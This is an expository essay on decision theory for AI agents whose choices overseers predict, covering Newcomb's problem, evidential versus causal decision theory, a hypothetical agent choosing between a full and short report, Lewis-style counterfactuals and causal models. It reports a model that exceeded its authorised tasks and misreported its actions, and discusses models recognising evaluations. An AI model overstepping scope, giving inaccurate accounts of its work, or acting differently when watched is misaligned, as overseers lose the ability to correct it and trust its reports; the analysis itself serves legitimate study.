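# Decision theory for AI agents whose choices are predicted by their overseers

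## How being predicted turns an agent's choice into Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. Its main versions agree about most choices but disagree when somebody has predicted what the agent will do and acted on that prediction before the agent chooses. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since.

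Newcomb's problem is relevant to AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because their overseers try to predict what they will do. A developer tests a model before release, predicts how it will behave, and uses that prediction to decide whether to release it and what access and resources to give it. An agent that later acts under those decisions is in much the same position as the chooser in Newcomb's problem. What it should do depends on which decision theory is right, if any single one is. Part of the dispute is over an older philosophical question about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Overseers also have to consider whether they can train a model to follow one theory, and whether they should.

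### The two boxes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes Newcomb's problem with its usual sums. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor forecast.

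| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent takes the option. For Newcomb's problem, the simplest approach is to measure utility in dollars.

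An agent can sometimes choose without using probabilities, by checking whether one option dominates another, meaning that it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, since it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. But dominance reasoning is sound only where the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely.

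The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole disagreement between the two theories to two senses of "independent". A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performs the act leaves the probability of the state unchanged. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. For example, when a coin's bias is unknown, heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable because it suggests that the coin is biased towards heads, but the first toss has no influence on the second.

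Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats each act as evidence about the state of the world and chooses the act with the best expected results. It weights each outcome by the probability of the corresponding state given the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best expected results, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. CDT has several formal versions, which agree about Newcomb's problem.

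Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that the predictor got it right. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 plus 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000, so EDT favours one-boxing. Under CDT, the agent uses the same probability of getting the million for both acts, because nothing it does now can move money into or out of the box. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

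### The report case

The same structure fits a more ordinary setting, a hypothetical case that will serve as the running example. An AI agent finishes a task and must write either a full or a short report on what it did. It loses 1 point for the effort of writing the full report and nothing for the short one, where points stand for whatever the agent is trying to obtain. Before the agent starts writing, its overseer forecasts which report it will write. If the forecast is "full", the overseer credits the agent with a budget worth 100 points and does not take it back afterwards. If the forecast is "short", the agent gets no budget. The agent knows these rules and how accurate the overseer's forecasts are, but it cannot look up its balance until it has handed in the report.

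| | Overseer forecast "full" | Overseer forecast "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Write the full report | 99 | −1 |
| Write the short report | 100 | 0 |

The short report dominates, by one point in either column. Now let r be the accuracy of the forecast, meaning the probability that it is correct given the report the agent actually writes. The expected utilities under EDT are:

- full report: 99r − (1 − r) = 100r − 1
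- short report: 100(1 − r) + 0r = 100(1 − r)

Under EDT, the full report is better when 100r − 1 exceeds 100(1 − r), which means r must be above 0.505. If r is 0.9, the full report is worth 89 and the short one 10. Under CDT, let p be the probability that the overseer has already granted the budget. Since p is the same for either report, the full report is worth 100p − 1 and the short one 100p. The short report is therefore better by one point whatever the value of p.

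The threshold for conflict is low because the prize is large compared with the sacrifice. EDT favours making the sacrifice when the predictor's accuracy, r, exceeds one half plus the sacrifice divided by twice the prize. For Newcomb's boxes, the statistician Radford Neal puts the threshold at 0.5005 with the usual sums, and at 0.55 if the million shrinks to ten times the visible amount (*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, 2026). So a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough to make the theories conflict. Nozick thought that near-certainty was crucial, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6. Neal, who favours two-boxing in such cases, doubts that everyone would and expects many to take only one. Anyone who follows EDT should write the full report at 0.6, where it is worth 59 points against 40.

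EDT recommends a full report only if the probability of the budget given a full report exceeds its probability given a short one by enough, which in the report case means by more than 0.01. An overseer can be highly accurate overall without creating any such gap. Suppose that 95 in every 100 agents write full reports and the overseer forecasts "full" for all of them. The overseer is right 95 per cent of the time, but every agent has the budget, so writing a short report is no evidence of lacking it. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a difficulty of this sort in 1975. Neal avoids it by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, as the formulas above also assume.

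The forecast must also remain informative given everything the agent knows about itself. In a story that Neal uses as an example, a predictor asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would gain her nothing. An AI agent would be in the same position if it knew that its overseer forecast "short" for every model of its type, or if it could read its balance. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, find that EDT agrees with CDT when both boxes are transparent, because the choice carries no further information about contents that the chooser can already see.

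Finally, the choice has to be a one-off. If the overseer will read this report before setting the next budget, writing in full has an ordinary causal benefit, and CDT may favour it too. Many real arrangements between overseers and agents are probably repeated like this, and in those the two theories need not conflict.

### Why AI agents are easier to predict than people

It is doubtful that any person has ever faced Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has called it science-fictional, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* takes the same view. Neal disagrees. He argues that groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they presumably differ in how often they take one box, and a predictor with good records could use those differences to exceed the threshold. But he expects that practical, ethical and financial obstacles will keep anyone from running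 the experiment.

Most of these obstacles don't apply to software. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-infallible predictors of their behaviour, whereas an AI system's source code or weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) can be copied or inspected by others. An overseer with a copy of the agent can put it in the agent's situation and see what it does, though this raises its own difficulties because the copy may reason just as the agent does. An overseer can also test the system thousands of times under controlled conditions, which is impossible with a person because they would remember the earlier trials.

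Acting unpredictably protects an agent less than one might expect. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out that even if an AI system acts pseudo-randomly, anyone who has its code can still predict the probabilities behind its choices. If the code is too complicated for that, they can estimate the probabilities by sampling the system's choices. In the paper's model, the environment responds to the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it picks each act. In the report case, the overseer would estimate the probability q that the agent writes the full report, then grant the budget with probability q. The agent's expected result is 100q minus the q points it expects to lose by writing in full, or 99q, which is highest if it always writes the full report. At any given q, however, the short report is still worth one point more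 than the full one.

Bell and colleagues think such situations are common wherever AI systems deal with other agents. Their main example is a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. If engineers let it choose at random each day, other drivers will not know which style to expect, and the trial may show that careful driving is better. But once thousands of careful cars are on the road and everyone knows how they drive, other drivers cut in front of them, and careful driving loses some of its advantage. The other drivers are the predictors, because they respond to what they know of the car's policy before it makes any particular manoeuvre.

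Developers now also make explicit forecasts of how their models will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. Researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have the new model write a new one. They then count how often the new replies show an unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool, and treat the result as a forecast of how often it will occur after release. Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15.

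*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for an older set of difficult test prompts. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21.

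These forecasts concern rates over many conversations, while the overseer in the report case forecasts a single choice, and this difference affects the expected-value calculation. Neal imagines a population in which half the choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and a predictor who can tell the two groups apart perfectly. In the report case, the equivalent overseer forecasts "full" for the first group and "short" for the second, and is right 80 per cent of the time. If an agent does not know its group, its report gives it strong evidence about its budget, and EDT applies with r at 0.8. If it knows it is in the first group, it already knows that it has the budget. A short report is then one of the 20 per cent that the overseer expects from this group, and even EDT favours writing it. How far a rate forecast creates a Newcomb problem therefore depends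 on how well the agent knows its own tendencies.

### A release decision in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026),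 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after dropping the earlier release.

This resembles the report case in the order of events. An overseer observed a sample of the model's behaviour, concluded how it would treat users, and made a consequential decision before the model had interacted with any of them. The model's release corresponds to the budget in the report case. One of the failings also happened to involve reporting.

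In other respects the match is poor. In the report case, the agent wants the budget and knows how the overseer allots it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have had no preference about its release, and no idea that its release depended on its conduct. Models do often recognise tests. In OpenAI's June study, GPT-5.2 labelled conventional evaluations as tests almost every time, though it labelled simulated deployment as a test in only 5.1 per cent of cases, against 5.4 per cent for real traffic. Later models may recognise tests more often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. But a model can recognise a test without knowing what decision depends on it or caring about the result.

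There are also two structural differences. First, the model's conduct in the tests was among the causes of OpenAI's decision, so a model that wanted to be released would have had a causal reason to behave well in them, and both CDT and EDT would have recommended it. Second, the unfavourable forecast prevented the choice it was about. An agent whose overseer forecasts "short" still writes a report, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the users with whom it might have behaved well or badly.

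A favourable decision comes closer. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes among its evidence a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Everything GPT-6 Astra has done for its users since then came after both the forecast and the decision to release it. But OpenAI also monitors the model's use of tools in deployment and can act on what it finds. Bad conduct could therefore still cause a worse outcome for the model, which the report case rules out by stipulation.

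## What would have happened otherwise, and where Lewis's similarity gives no answer

Suppose the overseer in the report case forecast "full" and granted the budget, and the agent then wrote the full report and finished with 99 points. Anyone who thinks it should have written the short report is assuming that it would still have had the budget if it had done so. If that is true, the agent gave up a point for nothing, but if the budget would have been missing, writing the full report saved it from finishing with zero. The assumption is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have been the case had something been otherwise. The earliest versions of CDT weight each outcome by the probability that the agent would get it if it performed the act, so their advice is only as definite as the counterfactuals are.

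### Lewis's truth condition

Much of the debate uses David Lewis's account of counterfactuals from *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). His account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways everything could have been. It counts "If A were the case, C would be the case" as true when some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Roughly, this means that C holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds.

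Whether a counterfactual is true then depends largely on what "similar" means. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that the definition seems to make some plainly true counterfactuals false, such as "If Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war." A world where he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that offhand judgements of resemblance are the wrong guide. He proposed starting from counterfactuals that people confidently accept and looking for a similarity relation that makes them true.

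For example, a cup stands near the edge of a table at noon, and nobody touches it. If Ana had knocked it off, it would have broken. For simplicity, Lewis assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that both obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or at none. The candidate worlds below are modelled on those in his Nixon example.

| World | What happens | Violations of our laws | Exact match with our world |
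|---|---|---|---|
| Broken cup | A few extra neurons fire in Ana's brain, she knocks the cup off and it breaks | One small | Until just before noon |
| Lawful | Ana knocks the cup off because the past was different | None | At no time |
| Lucky cup | As in the broken-cup world, but a second violation keeps the cup whole | Two small | Until just before noon |
| Clean-up | The cup falls, then violations everywhere remove every trace of the fall | One small, one huge | Except for a short interval |

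The counterfactual is true only if the broken-cup world is closer than its rivals. It is closer than the lawful world if a long stretch of exact match is worth a small violation of law. It is closer than the lucky-cup world if approximate resemblance is not worth even a small violation. The unbroken cup makes that world look more like ours, but the fall has still left a noise, a mark on the floor and a memory in Ana's head, so the two worlds never match exactly again. And it is closer than the clean-up world if avoiding a huge violation matters more than matching the whole of the future. Lewis arrives in this way at a ranking of priorities, his similarity ordering for ordinary counterfactuals:

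1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match with the actual world as big as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give approximate resemblance little or no weight, even in matters that people care about greatly.

None of these priorities refers to the direction of time. Lewis still concludes that the past stays as it was while the future varies, because events leave many traces. One misfiring neuron is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but bringing it back into exact agreement would require a separate violation of the laws of nature for every trace. He considered stipulating that the past stays fixed until shortly before the supposed event, and accepted that this works in most ordinary cases. But it cannot handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and it would rule out time travel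 and precognition by definition. Adam Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's derivation fails in many ordinary cases because of thermodynamically irreversible processes (those, such as melting, that in practice run only one way). If he is right, anyone who wants a fixed past may have to stipulate it.

In the report case, Lewis's ranking favours the short report. The closest world where the agent writes it matches ours exactly until just before the agent chooses. Then something tiny goes wrong, perhaps a flipped bit in the hardware, and the agent writes the short report. The overseer has already made its forecast and granted the budget, so the agent finishes with 100 points. Worlds that depart from ours earlier, and where the overseer forecasts "short", match ours exactly for less time. Their only additional similarity to ours is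 that the overseer is right, which is an approximate resemblance.

### When worlds tie for closeness

Sometimes no single world is closest. Suppose a coin stays in its owner's pocket, and how it would land if tossed is a matter of chance. A world where it is tossed and lands heads and one where it is tossed and lands tails can match ours equally well up to the toss, and neither needs more violations of law than the other. No heads world is closer than every tails world, so on Lewis's truth condition it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed. For the same reason, it is false that it would have landed tails.

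Two possible worlds can tie for closest to ours even when no chance is involved. Bizet was a French composer and Verdi an Italian one. If they had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and according to *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?*, there is no good reason to call either world closer to ours.

Such cases conflict with conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have been true if A had been, or C would not have been true if A had been. The principle implies that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed. Ordinary speech seems to support it. Denying that something would have happened appears equivalent to claiming that it would not have happened, as Patrick Todd, Rabern and Schwarz describe in *Illusions of Commutativity*, although they call this appearance an illusion in their title. *Talking about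 worlds* cites Lewis's own concession that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

Lewis still rejected conditional excluded middle, partly because of how he understood "might". He took "if the owner had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads" to mean that it is false that the coin would not have landed heads. That seems right. But conditional excluded middle requires that the coin either would have landed heads or would not have, so if it might have landed heads, it would have. By the same reasoning, anything that might have happened would have happened. Since the coin might equally have landed tails, it would have landed both ways. To avoid this result, Lewis kept his reading of "might" and gave up conditional excluded middle.

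Robert Stalnaker, who developed a similar theory of conditionals, kept the principle. He treated each supposition as picking out a single closest world, but allowed that ordinary usage may leave open which world that is. To handle such cases, he used supervaluation, a technique Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1960s. A sharpening is an admissible way of making a vague term precise. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. In the coin example, the coin lands heads in the selected world on some sharpenings and tails on the others. "It would have landed heads or it would have landed tails", where "or" joins two full conditionals, is therefore true, though neither conditional is true. Lewis counts each conditional as false and Stalnaker counts each as indeterminate, but they agree that there is no fact about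 which way the coin would have landed, which is called counterfactual indeterminacy.

Other defenders of conditional excluded middle accept much more controversial consequences. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle is valid and that it implies, among other things, that physicalism is false and that no two things can share all their qualitative properties.

Ties cause trouble for the simplest counterfactual decision theory. Dmitri Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose it is indeterminate which loss would result, so that neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true in any world. The agent then gives both a probability of zero, so the formula values the bet at zero, and a sure loss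 appears as good as not betting. Supervaluation does not help, because it makes only the disjunction of the two conditionals true, and the formula requires one of them to be true.

Lewis's own decision theory avoids the problem by using counterfactuals about chances. Even if there is no fact about how the coin would land, it may still be true that the coin would have an even chance of landing heads. The bet is then worth −$99.50, the average of −$99 and −$100, so the agent should refuse it.

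The same method handles ties in the report case. The agent could have worded its short report in countless ways, and many of the corresponding worlds may be equally close to ours. These ties don't matter, because the agent has the budget in all of those worlds. Tied worlds can also differ in something that affects the score. Suppose the overseer audits half of all reports at random, whatever their length, and an audit lowers the agent's score by 10 points. There may be no fact about whether the short report that the agent never wrote would have been audited. But its chance of an audit would have been one half, so with the budget in place the short report has an expected score of 95, still one point more than the full report's 94.

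This works only if every tied world contains the same forecast, and they may not if the overseer forecasts very late. Lewis allows for a brief transition before any supposed event. If a match was lying a foot away from the matchbox, for example, it would have had to move to the box before it could be struck. He adds that the transition might happen in several ways, with no fact about which. If the overseer makes its forecast by reading the agent's internal activity just as the agent starts to plan its report, the forecast falls within the transition, and the tied worlds may contain different forecasts. There may then be no fact about whether the agent would still have had the budget if it had written the short report.

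### The standard reading and the backtracking reading

The other source of indeterminacy is vagueness about which similarities count. Lewis illustrates it with an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud, and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous by nature, would help him.

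Each conclusion seems reasonable given the argument for it, but they cannot both be right at once. Lewis explains this by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that different contexts resolve the vagueness differently. On the standard reading, the quarrel still happened and Jim has somehow overcome his pride. On the backtracking reading, a different present implies a different past. Lewis compares this to asking what Caesar would have done if he had commanded in the Korean War. We may say that he would have used the atom bomb if we adapt him to modern warfare, or catapults if we leave his knowledge as it was.

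The report case has the same two readings. On the standard reading, the forecast would still have been "full" if the agent had written the short report, and the agent would have received 100 points instead of the 99 it actually got. On the backtracking reading, the overseer is reliable, so it would have forecast the short report. There would then have been no budget, and the agent would have finished with 0. Changing the reading therefore changes which report was better, which an audit or a choice of wording could not do. The rest of the decision theory stays the same, since an agent can apply the same formula to counterfactuals on either reading.

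Kevin Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, shows the reversal for Newcomb's problem. He uses Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of CDT, which weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals and which they intended to favour two-boxing. Dorst supposes that the predictor is right in all nearby worlds as well as in ours. The closest world where the agent takes one box is nearby, so the predictor foresaw that choice and the million is in the opaque box. In the closest world where the agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresaw that too, and the opaque box is empty. Dorst values the million at 100 and the thousand at 10, so one-boxing is worth 100 and two-boxing 10, and Gibbard and Harper's formula favours one-boxing.

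Dorst argues that the supposition is natural. An agent who believed that the predictor often went wrong in nearby worlds could hardly be confident that it was right in this one, because the agent might, for all it knows, be in one of those worlds. But the predictor's reliability doesn't show that it is right in the closest two-boxing world. Its record covers only cases where the actual laws of nature held between the forecast and the choice. In the closest two-boxing world on Lewis's ranking, those laws are violated in that interval, and an error there is compatible with a perfect record everywhere else. To get his result, Dorst needs an ordering that counts the predictor's success as an important similarity, and the 1979 ranking gives it little weight or none. He does allow that defenders of CDT can avoid the result by stating the theory in terms of causation instead of counterfactuals.

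Lewis gives several reasons for treating the standard reading as the default. When people reason about what would happen if the present were different, they freely use what they know about the past. Lewis's example is that if he were acting otherwise now, he would be avenging a wrong done to him last year, and he finds it absurd to ask whether the wrong would still have taken place. Backtracking arguments persuade people only briefly. When someone asks whether Jim's pride has cost him anything, the natural answer is that it hasn't, because Jack would have refused him anyway, and this answer assumes that the quarrel happened. Backtracking claims also tend to need special grammar, such as "there would have to have been". And if backtracking were unlimited, counterfactuals would be of little use, since nobody knows enough about how all of history would have differed.

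Lewis also has a theoretical reason for favouring the standard reading, on which the future depends counterfactually on the present but the past does not. Because he analyses causation in terms of counterfactual dependence, this asymmetry would explain why causes normally come before their effects. It would also explain why people think of the future as open and the past as fixed.

Most of this is fairly strong evidence about how people talk, but weaker evidence for a claim about rational choice. The question about Jim's pride is the most relevant part, because it concerns what he would have got by acting differently. But Jack's anger is not a prediction of whether Jim will ask, so the example doesn't test the disputed intuitions, which are about predictors. The theoretical reason cannot settle the matter either. Lewis builds the standard reading into his analysis of causation, so a critic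 who doubts that agents should deliberate with that reading can raise the same doubt about deliberating with causation. The backtracking reading is still an option, and Terence Horgan used it to defend one-boxing.

### Morgenbesser's coin

Even people who accept the standard reading disagree about the ranking. The best-known test case comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. In Yael Loewenstein's version, from *Morgenbesser's Coin*, a machine fires a single photon at two slits, and a coin lands heads or tails depending on which slit the photon enters. The outcome is pure chance. Lucky bets on tails, and his bet has no influence on the machine. Susan then presses the machine's button, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree at once that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won.

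Lewis's ranking does not give that verdict. Exact match with our world ends when Lucky places a different bet. After that, the coin can land either way without violating any law, so Lewis's first three priorities leave the heads worlds and the tails worlds tied. Giving approximate resemblance a little weight doesn't reliably break the tie. Heads worlds resemble ours in the result of the toss, while tails worlds resemble it in that Lucky loses his bet. Either resemblance could have the wider consequences, depending on how the story continues. Lewis knew of the case and said he could not explain why approximate resemblance seemed to matter in some examples and not in others.

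The usual repair is to count only facts that are causally independent of the supposed change. The result of the toss counts because it is independent of Lucky's bet, but whether he wins depends on the bet and so doesn't count. This repair creates a considerable problem for anyone who, like Lewis, wants to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, because it already uses causation to explain them.

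Loewenstein thinks the repair is unnecessary because the popular verdict is probably wrong. Changing Lucky's bet takes us to a different world, where a chance process can come out differently even if nothing interferes with it. She suggests that people resist this because they rarely meet events as random as the photon's behaviour. If a basketball player's throw has a 99.9 per cent chance of going in, we can safely say it would still have gone in if some irrelevant detail had been different, but we can't safely say the same about a photon outcome that had a 50 per cent chance.

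The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects for a different reason in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*. He argues that the 1979 ranking applies only to deterministic worlds, so a case about chance doesn't test it and Lewis should not have let the case influence his fourth priority. Robbie, a commenter on Schwarz's post, disagrees. He imagines someone who could have called the bet while the coin was in the air, standing so close that their breath would have disturbed its fall. He thinks people would say that this person would have won, even if the laws were deterministic. Schwarz replies that the intuition becomes doubtful if the bet really could have changed how the coin landed. Robbie guesses that such intuitions are widespread but not very stable.

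This dispute does not affect the report case, because the overseer makes its forecast before the agent chooses, and on the standard reading all parties hold that forecast fixed. It would matter if the overseer granted the budget by a random draw while the agent was writing, with the same probability q whichever report it wrote. Suppose the draw succeeds and the agent writes the full report. On the popular verdict about Morgenbesser's coin, the agent would still have had the budget if it had written the short report. On Loewenstein's view, we can say only that it would have had a chance q of getting the budget. Before the draw, the short report is better on either view. The disagreement is about whether the agent can later say that it lost a point by writing the full report.

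### Causal models

Causal models avoid rankings of similarity. The modeller lists the variables that matter, draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and writes an equation for how each one depends on its causes. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken another value, the modeller deletes its equation, sets it to that value and recalculates. This represents an intervention, a change imposed from outside, independent of the variable's usual causes.

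Reuben Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains the method with a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Suppose that all of this has happened, and we want to know whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. We delete the equation that connects this rifleman to the captain and set his action to "does not fire". The captain has still signalled, the second rifleman still fires, and the prisoner dies. Deleting the equation stops us from reasoning backwards that the captain must not have signalled and that the prisoner would therefore have lived.

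A simple model of the report case works in the same way. Let T be 1 if the agent's training has disposed it to write full reports and 0 if not. Let F be 1 if the overseer forecasts "full", and let R be 1 if the agent writes the full report. The equations are:

- F = T
- R = T
- points = 100F − R

If T is 1, the agent gets 99 points. Setting R to 0 leaves F at 1 and raises the score to 100, which matches the standard reading without any comparison of worlds. Setting T to 0 makes both F and R equal to 0, and the agent gets no points. The backtracking reading gives the same score, but here the past changes only because the intervention comes earlier. The model gives a definite score for each intervention, but it does not show whether an agent deciding what to report should think of itself as setting R or T.

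The definiteness is stipulated. Gallow points out that interventionist versions of CDT expressly hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences, whether or not English counterfactuals always work that way. Brian Skyrms had done something similar in the early 1980s because he found ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous to use. Models with equations also settle the coin cases by stipulation. They represent chance as a background factor that has a definite value in each case and isn't changed by an intervention elsewhere. In such a model, Lucky would have won his bet, and there is a definite way that even an untossed coin would have landed. Anyone who agrees with Loewenstein about Morgenbesser's coin will regard this as an error.

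Stern reports that James Woodward, a leading defender of the interventionist approach, found Lewis's priorities too unclear to give definite answers, wrong in some cases, and not obviously connected to why people care about counterfactuals. The causal approach has a logical problem of its own, which Rachael Briggs pointed out in 2012. When one counterfactual contains another, the method can break modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer C from A and "if A, then C". This happens because an intervention changes the model even when it sets a variable to the value it already had. In the firing squad example, if one intervenes to make the first rifleman fire, he no longer depends on the captain, so the prisoner would still have died if the captain had not signalled. The first rifleman does in fact fire, but it doesn't follow that the prisoner would have died without the signal, because in the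 original model neither rifleman would have fired without it.

The statistician Arvid Sjölander builds a model of this kind for Newcomb's problem in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026). The predictor's forecast and the agent's choice both depend on the agent's decision theory and its background, such as age and education. The choice also depends on the agent's beliefs. The model has no arrow from the choice to the forecast, because the forecast comes first. The agent receives x for taking the second box and z if the predictor expected it to leave that box. Intervening on the choice cannot change whether the agent gets z, so two-boxing is better by x.

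Sjölander then considers a different intervention, in which a policy-maker decides which theory a whole population will follow and wants the highest average payoff. He assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, while CDT agents take both. Δ is the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. CDT agents gain x from the second box and lose zΔ on average because two-boxing is forecast more often, so CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z. This threshold is 0.001 with the usual sums in the boxes and 0.01 in the report case.

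EDT's threshold in the report case was also 0.01, but it applied to how strongly the report indicates the budget, whereas Sjölander's applies to how much the forecast would change if somebody changed the agent's decision theory. Suppose an overseer bases its forecast only on the agent's developer, and agents from some developers write full reports much more often. An agent that does not know its developer may find that its report is good evidence about its budget, so under EDT it writes the full report. But imposing a different theory on the agents would not change any forecast, so Δ would be zero, and agents in a population using CDT would each do better by one point.

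The result therefore depends on the arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast. Sjölander describes the model as his reading of Newcomb's problem, and includes the arrow because he thinks it fits the usual statement of the problem. He suggests that the agent's theory would affect the forecast if the predictor could observe things the theory influences, such as eye movements or neural activity, but not if the predictor knew only the agent's age and education. He also calls it logically impossible for the choice to affect an earlier forecast. Lewis was unwilling to claim this much, because he wanted an account of counterfactuals that left precognition possible.

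## The causal answer, which holds the prediction fixed

The causal answer requires only that the agent is confident that its own choice does not affect this particular forecast. A follower of CDT can accept that some choices might affect earlier forecasts. By the time the agent in the report case starts to write, only the length of the report is still up to it, and on the causal view it should deliberate only about that.

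The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as putting efficacy before auspiciousness. An act is efficacious if it produces a good outcome and auspicious if it is a sign of one. Most good choices are both. Studying, for example, helps a student pass and is also a sign that she will. Writing the full report is only auspicious, because agents that write it usually have the budget, but the only effect of writing it is to lose a point.

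### Good news and good results

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow illustrates the causal view with an agent who can take either a left box or a right box. If a predictor forecast "left", each box holds $100, and if it forecast "right", each holds $10. The agent is certain that the forecast is accurate. Under EDT the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10, so the agent should take the left one. Under CDT the two are equally good, because both boxes hold the same amount whichever forecast was made.

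Gallow grants that taking the left box is the intuitive choice. He thinks the intuition comes from confusing control over one's beliefs with control over the world. As the agent leans towards the left box, it gains evidence that the boxes hold $100 and should become more confident that they do. It can therefore control how confident it should be, but not how much money the boxes hold. Lewis called choosing on this basis "managing the news" and thought it irrational.

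To break the illusion, Gallow suggests taking the position of a friend who can see inside the boxes. Whatever the friend sees, there is no reason to prefer the left one. Yet a chooser who follows EDT would pay up to $90 for it, even if the friend could see that the right box held the same $100 for free. In the report case, an engineer who can read the agent's balance is in the friend's position. Whether or not the balance shows the budget, the engineer can see that the short report would leave the agent one point better off.

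This explains how people could be misled, but it does not show that they are. The agent has to act on its own information, and a defender of EDT can deny that the agent should defer to someone who knows more but cannot tell it anything. Gallow himself expects some readers to reject his lesson.

The causal argument is the same even if the overseer's forecast is certain to be right. In that case, an agent that writes the full report is certain to get 99 points, and one that writes the short report is certain to get none. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that even then an agent should choose based on what its choice causes. The agent with 99 points already had the budget, so it would have had 100 if it had written the short report.

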